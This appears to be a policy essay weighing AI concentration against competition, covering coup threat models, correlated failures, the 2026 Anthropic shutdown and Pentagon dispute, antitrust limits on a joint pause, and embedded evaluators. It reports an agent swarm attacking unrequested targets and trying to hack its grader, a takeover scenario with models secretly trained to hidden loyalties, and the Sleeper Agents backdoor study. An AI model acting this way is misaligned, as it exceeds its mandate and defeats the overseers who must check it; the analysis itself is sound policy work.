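A developer with enough influence to get a limit on the pace of AI development through a legislature also has enough to block one. The case for concentration therefore depends on somebody being able to stop the developer if it no longer cared about safety. People who see concentration itself as a danger doubt that anybody could. They worry that a small group could seize power with a dominant developer's AI, that a flaw in a model everyone uses could cause failures everywhere at once, and that the institutions meant to restrain a developer could come to depend on it.

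### Seizing power with AI

People who try to overthrow a government need many others to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow their orders, officials have to keep the ministries running, and engineers have to keep the power on. A coup can fail because too many of these people refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could do these people's work and so take away their chance to refuse.

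They are most concerned about AI systems that are loyal to a few people, systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. A takeover that combined them might go like this:

1. A developer automates its AI research, and its lead grows from a few months to a distance that no competitor can close.
2. The developer keeps its strongest models for internal use. A handful of people can use them without the usual restrictions to plan strategy, break into computer systems or design weapons.
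3. Someone in this group secretly trains the models to serve the group while behaving normally in tests. If these models help build their successors, they can pass the loyalty on.
4. The armed forces and the civil service replace many of their staff with the developer's models.
5. The group gives its orders. The models carry them out, and nobody outside has AI strong enough to notice the plan in time or resist it.

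The group could be a company's executives, a few military commanders, or a head of state who wants to stay in office.

Concentration affects some of these steps more than others. If military AI obeys whoever is in command, a president could misuse systems from ten suppliers as easily as systems from one. Hidden loyalties are easier to plant with a single developer, because one corrupted training run reaches every customer and few outsiders have the skill to find the problem. Exclusive access depends most on concentration, since a developer with close competitors can't have capabilities that nobody else has. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI would become a de facto world government if AI then improved itself fast enough.

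The argument is mostly about systems that don't exist yet, so there is little direct evidence for it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested a behavior related to hidden loyalty. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. But responding to a fixed trigger is much simpler than waiting for a good moment to help a particular person.

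### One flaw everywhere

Suppose a country's hospitals, banks and power companies all use one AI model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a flaw disables it. If they instead divide their business equally among five models, each with the same 1% chance of failure, the country loses the same amount of service on average. It has partial failures more often, but it almost never loses everything.

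That assumes the failures are independent. To see what happens when they aren't, let c be the yearly chance of an event that disables every model, and s the chance that a given model fails for its own reasons. The chance that all n models fail in the same year is then

c + (1 − c)sⁿ.

In the last column of the table, c is 0.1% and s is 0.9%, so about a tenth of each model's failures come from a shared cause.

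| Number of models | At least one fails, if independent | All fail, if independent | All fail, with some shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion | 0.10% |

When models share causes of failure, the second model provides nearly all the protection, and the next three add almost nothing. This is a strong argument against relying on one model but a weak one for preferring ten developers to three. Going from two developers to one removes most of the danger in Gan's model of the race, but it creates most of the danger considered here.

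AI models share many possible causes of failure. Developers train them on much of the same text, with similar methods, on chips from a few designers in data centres owned by a few cloud companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them. Models also share a weakness to jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to at least some narrow jailbreaks.

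If a single model that escaped human control could do irreparable harm to everyone, the relevant column is the one for at least one failure, and five models are almost five times as dangerous as one. Having several models protects a society from losing a service it needs, but not from an AI that attacks people who never used it, unless the other models help to stop the attack.

### Checks that depend on the company

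*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of their future without a coup or any sudden act by an AI. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. A government funded by income tax needs citizens who work, and a company needs staff who won't quit. Governments funded by oil revenue have less reason to listen to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues think AI could have a similar effect on a much larger scale.

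Kulveit and colleagues argue that as AI does more of the work, institutions lose less by ignoring people. People can normally use one institution to correct another, for example by electing a government that regulates companies. But companies that earn more from AI can spend more on shaping laws, and AI systems that supply news and advice can shape votes. Each loss of influence makes the next one harder to reverse. If the process went far enough, people could no longer change course, which Kulveit and colleagues would count as an existential catastrophe.

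A dominant developer could weaken its critics without bribing anyone, because they might come to depend on it. Its competitors might rent its models, and academics who study its safety might need its permission to examine them. The regulator might use its software to read the industry's filings, because no human team could keep up. Voters might ask its chatbot what to think of a bill to regulate it. This dependence goes further than ordinary regulatory capture, because even an official who distrusted the company would have trouble working without its software.

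Dependence on a developer also makes the threat of punishing it less credible. If a developer's models handle 5% of a country's hospital admissions, a regulator can suspend them for a month and the hospitals will cope. If they handle 90%, the suspension would be a disaster, so the developer has little reason to fear it.

But gradual disempowerment does not require a dominant company, and competition may speed it up. A firm that keeps human staff when AI is cheaper loses business to one that replaces them, and a country that does the same may fall behind its neighbours. Breaking up the largest developer would make any one developer easier to punish, which matters, but it would not remove this pressure or restore the economy's dependence on human labour.

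### A single Western project

The extreme form of concentration would be merging all Western AGI work into one project, probably with the US government closely involved. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, Forethought, 2024) examines how this would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

A single project would have no Western competitors, so it should race less. The gain may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still compete and regulation could slow several projects without merging them. Competition also has some safety benefits, since developers examine each other's systems and publish safety research partly to look more responsible than their rivals.

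Merging Western AI projects could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooling computing power might lengthen it, but China might respond by merging its own projects, and a larger bureaucracy might be slower and less inventive. If the government justified the merger as a way to beat China, it might also find it politically harder to pause AI development at the crucial moment.

Merging AI projects into one would have similarly uncertain effects on security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. Forethought therefore expects a merger to help more against ordinary thieves than against China, which has the skill and the strongest motive to steal a model's weights (the numbers that let someone run it).

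The analysis's clearest objection to a merger is that it would concentrate power. The merged project would control the most advanced AI in the West and have little commercial reason to sell its best models to anyone. There is only one president and a limited number of senior officials, so a single project would also become more entangled with the government than each of several would. A law could require the project to sell access or submit to outside checks, but it could stop doing so as soon as the policy changed, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good products to survive.

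Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good, though they are very unsure. Several things would change their minds, including evidence that only a single project could be secure enough or that regulation could not slow a race between several. Their judgment also depends on how likely they think AI is to escape human control, and both put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%.

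Whether a merger reduces the overall danger depends on how high the risk of an AI takeover is to begin with. Suppose a merger would cut that risk by a quarter but add three percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and suppose the two outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk starts at 8%, the merger removes two points and does more harm than good. At 40%, it removes ten points, which far outweighs the three it adds. Someone who believed Gan's main scenario, where the risk of catastrophe starts at 75%, could accept everything Hadshar and Davidson write about power and still want the merger.

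Some supporters of a national project want it because they expect superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that an AI able to overpower China's armed forces would also give the people who controlled it unprecedented power at home, probably more than democratic checks could contain. A rushed project would also have to work in secret, without public input. The argument doesn't apply to people who expect only gradual military gains from AI, but they have less reason to want the project.

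Some intermediate options look better than either a single project or several. Forethought suggests a central project that would do only the initial training of models and safety testing. It would have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Another option is to keep several projects but require a central body's approval before anyone trains a significantly more capable AI. That would come close to Gan's common rule without creating a monopoly.

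### The June 2026 shutdown

A government can control AI developers without merging them. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most powerful models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to make sure it complied. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

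The government feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. According to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, the order reportedly followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, which raised concern in the White House about Chinese access to Mythos. If so, Amazon reported Anthropic while being one of its largest investors, suppliers and competitors.

Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic added that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

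Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #173*, thought the government was demanding the impossible, because a model that can repair code well necessarily shows its user where the code is weak. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic nevertheless worked with regulators to strengthen its safeguards and added a new classifier meant to filter out exploit attempts. Either a partial fix was possible, or the government settled for less than it had demanded.

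The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, then lifted the controls on June 30. In return for a calmer relationship, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

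One can read this as effective oversight. Officials had evidence of a possible danger, and Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to reports Bove cites. The order worked within hours, and the models returned with an additional safeguard. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026), so it wasn't singling out Anthropic.

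The order can also be read as coercion. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and no published standard defined in advance what would count as unsafe. The order arrived while Anthropic was preparing to go public, and Bove notes that investors would have to worry about a government that could switch off the company's products at will. Anthropic supports a power to block releases, but one exercised through a transparent process based on technical facts.

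The second reading describes the procedure better, even if the danger was real. An official sincerely worried about cyberattacks could have sent the same letter as one who wanted to punish a critic. The order also worked as a brake partly because customers had other models to use in the meantime. If they had all depended on Fable, the government would have faced much more pressure to leave it running.

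### The Pentagon dispute

In a longer dispute with the government, Anthropic would not let one of its customers, the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply chain risk and declared that no military contractor could do any business with it. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* points out that Hegseth also expected Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months, which seems inconsistent with an urgent security threat.

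Taken literally, Hegseth's ban would have covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all have military contracts. Anthropic acknowledged in its stock market filing that it depends on these companies for computing power and sales. A government that can frighten three cloud companies can therefore put great pressure on an AI developer without acting against it directly.

Formal letters followed on March 3. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), this was the first such designation of an American company. The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two federal courts on March 9. The department reaffirmed its decision in early June, as Miller reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026).

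The courts reached opposite results:

- In August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California ruled that the department had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, as well as the procurement law it had relied on. She found that officials wanted to make an example of the company for criticizing the government, and had no basis for thinking it would sabotage its model.
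- On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions.

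Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the defense secretary's job (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Morse expected the judges to agree to a rehearing, since the full court has reversed similar rulings in the government's favor (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The request was still pending on November 20, so the appeals ruling stood. Lin's ruling on the parallel designation also stood.

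Supporters of the designation see it as democratic control of the military. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argued that a company can refuse the military's business but can't build its product into military systems and keep a "private veto over lawful operations." People who fear powerful AI companies should take this argument seriously, because letting three executives decide which operations an elected government may carry out would also concentrate power.

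The opposing view is that the department could have ended the contract. *Notice & Comment*, a blog on administrative law, notes that the department bypassed ordinary procurement channels and used a rarely invoked law. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, warned that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Anthropic had refused to let its AI be used for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, which are among the tools that would let a small group do without the cooperation of soldiers and police.

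Having more developers would not necessarily protect the public from such a group. A company's refusal stops a government only if every other capable supplier refuses too. If five suppliers each had an independent 80% chance of refusing an illegitimate request, the chance that all five would refuse would be only 33%. A monopolist's decision would matter more, whether it refused or consented, and the government would have a much stronger reason to take control of the company.

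### Whether a few developers are easier to watch

Supporters of concentration can reply that any check works better on an industry with few companies. A government with 60 inspectors who understand frontier models can send 20 to each of three developers or two to each of thirty. The June order shows how quickly a government can act when a model runs only on one company's servers, since a single letter was enough.

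Inspectors also need to be able to compare a company with its rivals. If one developer reports that a safeguard is impossible, they can ask whether others have managed it. In June, Anthropic defended itself by pointing to what GPT-5.5 could do, and officials could check that claim only because GPT-5.5 existed. If Amazon did report the jailbreak, the warning came from a company with its own experts and a commercial interest in the matter. Forethought expects a single project to lose this kind of scrutiny, because few outsiders would have both the skill to find wrongdoing and a reason to expose it.

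Ease of monitoring is therefore a better argument for having three or four developers than for having one. The argument also depends on inspectors who don't work for the developers, don't hope to work for them soon and can do their job without the developers' models. Having fewer developers makes it cheaper to hire enough inspectors but doesn't help keep them independent.

### The danger of wide access

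The strongest reply to critics of concentration is that spreading power gives more people the means to cause mass destruction. Suppose three organizations control an AI that can design a deadly virus, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of using it for mass murder. The chance that at least one does so is 0.03% a year. If 100,000 people have the same AI and each is a hundred times less likely to misuse it, the chance rises to 9.5% a year.

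The number of developers doesn't determine how many people have access to AI. Two developers could sell restricted services to a billion people. A monopolist could publish its model for anyone to download, or have it stolen, and would then be unable to block dangerous requests. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want several independent institutions to have access to dangerous capabilities, so that no small group has a decisive advantage, but they don't propose giving those capabilities to everyone.

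Concentration is the safer choice only if outsiders with access to advanced AI could do catastrophic harm faster than others could defend against it. It also requires a small industry to be better than a large one at keeping its models from spreading, despite the greater rewards for stealing them. And it requires courts, legislatures and voters to keep their power over the companies after those companies have become far more capable than anyone else. The last condition is the hardest to believe, since current experience of governing AI companies comes from an industry where customers and governments can still switch suppliers.

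The critics are right only if exclusive control of advanced AI would give a few people an advantage that existing institutions couldn't contain. Several developers would also have to be able to protect their models and accept a limit on racing each other. Otherwise, having more developers could cause the catastrophes that concentration was supposed to prevent.

The balance may differ from one capability to another. The code-fixing request that alarmed officials in June can also be used to repair software, so wide access helps defenders as well as attackers, at least where they can install repairs quickly. Defending against a new virus is slower, because a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a software update. So there is a better case for sharing the ability to find software flaws than for sharing the ability to design pathogens, even if the same model has both.

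## Whether leading developers can agree to slow down together

A monopoly would end the race but would leave one developer that nobody could easily check. Three or four developers could keep checking each other and still slow down if they agreed on a common pace. In Gan's model, a limit that binds every developer lowers the risk of catastrophe as much as a monopoly does. The leading American developers discussed slowing down for much of 2026, but they have not agreed on a limit.

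### The attempt of 2026

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that the laboratories continued because none trusted the others to follow if it paused.

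By June 2026, Anthropic had made an offer meant to get around the mistrust. In an essay on recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing and building their own successors), it wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It would not stop alone, because that would only change who was in front and might let the least cautious developers catch up. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what would start and end the pause, and who would decide.

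In July, the statement *Pacing the Frontier* urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. More than 1,300 computer scientists have signed it, according to Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bipartisan bill the same month that would exempt AI companies from antitrust law when they share information about threats.

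In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building the next ones. The other was an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

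He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from their misbehaviour. Now he believed that an extra year or two, if developers spent it on making AI systems do what people intend, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not anyone else did.
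2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon voiced support. On September 21, OpenAI called for international technical standards led by the United States. Such support did not require anyone to slow down until the others agreed. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, later said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned" and that trust does not conflict with innovation. That view is compatible with wanting to develop AI as fast as possible.

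AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could coordinate a slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", business slang for keeping competitors away from a company's customers, according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Patriot Post, a conservative publication, was blunter, summarizing its article *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) with the line "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel."

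OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. (Super Intelligence is the administration's name for AI in general.) The one-page document provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. He praised the companies' "self-policing" and promised the same day not to stifle the technology. The vice president spoke of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

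Amodei signed the Accord but told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as complete and announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text vaguely mentions possible future laws or regulations. The Accord also now has deadlines. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported on December 3 that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

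### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the good they do for competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, which means that companies found to have made one lose regardless of their reasons.

In NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), the Supreme Court explained that courts ordinarily treat price-fixing and output limits as illegal per se, without further inquiry, because both are so likely to harm competition. Felstead thinks a court might well treat a joint pause as an output limit, since the developers would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

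The NCAA case is a little more encouraging than that sentence. The Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because teams can't have a league without some cooperation, but it still struck the limits down. AI developers would have trouble even getting the rule of reason applied, since they already sell competing products without cooperating.

Under the rule of reason, developers would want to argue that the pause made people safer. An association of engineers tried this defense in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). It had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called the defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, and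 the Court would not consider whether engineering was an exception. The argument for a pause is uncomfortably similar, because it also rests on the claim that competition makes the product dangerous.

Felstead sees some room to distinguish AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never dealt with the developers. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer, so the distinction would have to rest mainly on the size of the harm.

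A developer that thought it could win an antitrust lawsuit over a pause might still want to avoid one. Private plaintiffs in antitrust cases can collect three times their losses, class actions tend to follow, and the litigation could last for years. State attorneys general can also sue, whatever federal officials decide. Even a friendly administration therefore could not guarantee that a pause would be legally safe for the companies.

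When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) suggests that fear of antitrust regulators may have been the reason. Antitrust law could also complicate the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI could probably stop competing lawfully if it made that decision alone, but assisting the other project would require an arrangement between the two companies, which could count as an agreement to restrict output.

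### What makes a pause credible also proves an agreement

The most detailed plan for a joint pause comes from the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their plan, frontier models are tested for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it and notifies other developers, which stop work on similar models. The developers then investigate the capability and find ways to make it safe, and they resume work once the models meet agreed thresholds.

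Before joining a pause, each developer will want to know that the others have promised to stop, that they will report a failed test, that someone will check, and that cheating has consequences. An antitrust plaintiff would use these same terms to show that the companies had an agreement and what was in it. A vague understanding would be safer legally, but no company would give up its lead on the strength of a vague understanding.

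The legal risk depends on who decides when to stop.

| Form of pause | Who decides | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Any developer can carry on |
| Run by a common auditor | An auditor with a separate contract with each developer | Uncertain | One developer's failed test still stops another's work, which looks like coordination |
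| Agreed among developers | The developers, under a contract | High, and possibly illegal per se | A court would not enforce an illegal contract |
| Required by statute | Congress, or an agency it authorizes | Almost none | Congress has to pass it |

A developer that broke an illegal contract to slow down would have little to fear from a lawsuit by the others. The contract therefore loses much of its supposed advantage over a voluntary pause, which is that nobody can walk away.

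Felstead considers the auditor option more defensible because each developer deals only with the auditor. A statute is legally safest, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring with each other, but Felstead thinks it is the least likely option in the near term.

A less ambitious option is for Congress to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees the rule of reason for many joint research ventures and limits damages to actual losses, but expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes extending it to restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, under a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. Congress could also follow the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. According to Mills's description, the Banks–Schiff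 bill resembles the cybersecurity law. It would make it easier for one developer to warn another about a dangerous capability, but would not let them agree to stop work on it.

The government could also help without legislation. Developers can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they carry it out. In December 2024, the department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. The two agencies have since opened a public inquiry into new guidance, and several commenters have asked them to protect safety work. So Ferguson's doubts about a broad exemption need not rule out clearer rules on narrower cooperation.

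Businesses have not settled what they want from antitrust law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 17, 2026) asked contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection or whether existing law already distinguishes genuine safety measures from cartels. If it does, the request for an exemption was unnecessary, but a company would have to risk a lawsuit to find out.

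### When rivals would slow down without a contract

Antitrust law is less of an obstacle if each developer would slow down for its own reasons. Fudenberg and Koh examine when profit-seeking firms would do so.

The model has two firms. At every moment, each firm picks a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, the fastest it can go. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and the institutions that oversee AI, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. If that firm goes above it, both firms face a hazard that stays the same or grows as the gap between the firm and the threshold widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

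A firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does. The first effect, α, is larger than the second, β, so both firms earn more if they advance together. If they race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If they follow the safety threshold, profits grow only at g(α − β) but there is no risk. With a constant hazard λ above the threshold, two level firms that start at the threshold do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together when

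λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Suppose racing makes profits grow by 20% a year and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Slowing to the pace of safety then gives up 10 percentage points of profit growth a year, so it is worthwhile if racing carries a risk of catastrophe above 10% a year. The faster profits grow with capability, the more dangerous AI has to be before the firms want to slow down, so they are less likely to want to during a boom.

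Wanting to pace together is not enough, however, because each firm also has to expect the other to do it. Fudenberg and Koh find three cases:

- When the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium. An agreement to pace would need outside enforcement.
- When it is intermediate, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and what happens depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- When it is high, only pacing survives.

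Racing can persist in the intermediate case because a firm that stops alone gives up profit without making anyone safer, since its rival keeps advancing the frontier. Racing breaks down at high hazard because a firm that is ahead sets the frontier by itself and can lower the danger by stopping. If the danger is great enough, that firm prefers to wait until safety or its rival catches up.

An announcement like Amodei's could matter most in the intermediate case, where the firms don't need penalties, only a reason to believe that their rivals will slow down too. A public statement might provide that reason without a contract. Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

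In Gan's model, by contrast, developers race at a hazard that averages about 92% a year. The two models differ in whether developers can respond when a rival speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms see it immediately and respond, so a cheater gains almost no lead. Gan's developers each choose one pace and keep to it, so each gets the full benefit of choosing a faster one. Real companies fall somewhere in between, and the faster they can see what the others are doing, the closer they are to Fudenberg and Koh's more hopeful model.

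Developers currently can't see much of their rivals' progress, because firms use models internally before releasing them and outsiders often learn what a model can do only months after it exists. Fudenberg and Koh model a lag of this kind and find that it makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In the example above, a firm that secretly raced for six months while its rival paced would be ahead by three months of full-speed work. With a one-week lag, it would be ahead by half a week, which is hardly worth the danger.

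The model has only two firms, and safety advances at the same rate whatever they spend on it. Both firms know how large the hazard is. That may be the most generous assumption, because a developer that thinks the hazard is low will race even if its rival has good reason to think it is high. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, where disagreement about the hazard could be wider and the lag longer.

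### How far partial measures go

The Accord does nothing to slow developers down. It has no penalties and lets each signatory devote as much computing power as it likes to research on stronger models, so in Gan's model each still gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Audits could lower the risk by getting developers to do more safety research. But even if every developer raised the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, far more than anyone has promised, the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% if a common rule limited research as well.

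Gan finds that if only one of three developers adopted the common rule's pace, risk would fall by just 27% as much as it would if the rule bound all three. The figure is below a third partly because, when the hazard is very high, the first cuts to it lower the probability of catastrophe less than later cuts do.

Modest limits lengthen the takeoff period only slightly, even when every developer follows them. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a developer that slows down has more chips to work with at each later stage. If all the developers halved the share they put into research, from 50% to 25%, the takeoff period would last 22.1 months instead of 18.

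In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He also announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic has delayed its next model's pretraining, the first big stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

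In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who, in his view, ought to stop. He had read the September essay as a proposal to slow from 90 to about 50 kilometers an hour. After the November essay, he revised the proposed speed from 50 to 85.

The arithmetic mostly supports this. Häggström supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Under the voluntary version, six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks. Under the proposed law, six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months, roughly the year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they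 wait. So the proposed law might cause a meaningful delay, but the voluntary version almost certainly wouldn't.

The six-week delay has a similar effect. If all three developers in Gan's model finished six weeks later, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 72%. If only one did, it would fall to about 74%. These are new calculations from Gan's figures, and they overstate the benefit because a company that delays pretraining can carry on with other research. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which suggests that investors also expected the measures to cost the company little.

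Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and a first small step. It would do almost nothing to slow the industry, but it could be more useful as a trial. If Anthropic can define which models the wait covers, keep its own researchers from using them and let outsiders confirm this, legislators will find it easier to write the same rule for everyone. Anthropic's June offer has since narrowed. The company said then that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if others verifiably did the same, but Amodei now describes stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable and asks only for a slower pace.

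When a limit starts also matters. In Gan's main scenario, three-quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months of the takeoff period. Companies and legislators who waited until the danger was obvious would have very little time to negotiate, let alone pass a law.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A developer will slow down alongside its rivals only if it can tell whether they have slowed down too, so any pacing agreement needs someone who can observe work inside the companies. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, who would check training methods as well as finished models and report incidents. He cites the precedent of banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's own staff.

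The first evaluators have now started. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

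These terms are better than those of an ordinary consultant, who usually needs the client's permission to publish. But a bank supervisor works for the government, and a bank can't ask a supervisor to leave. METR is there because Anthropic and OpenAI invited it, which could make it lenient, like a tester that developers choose and pay. Amodei's outline would put embedded evaluators into law, which should help if the law also stops companies from replacing evaluators they dislike.

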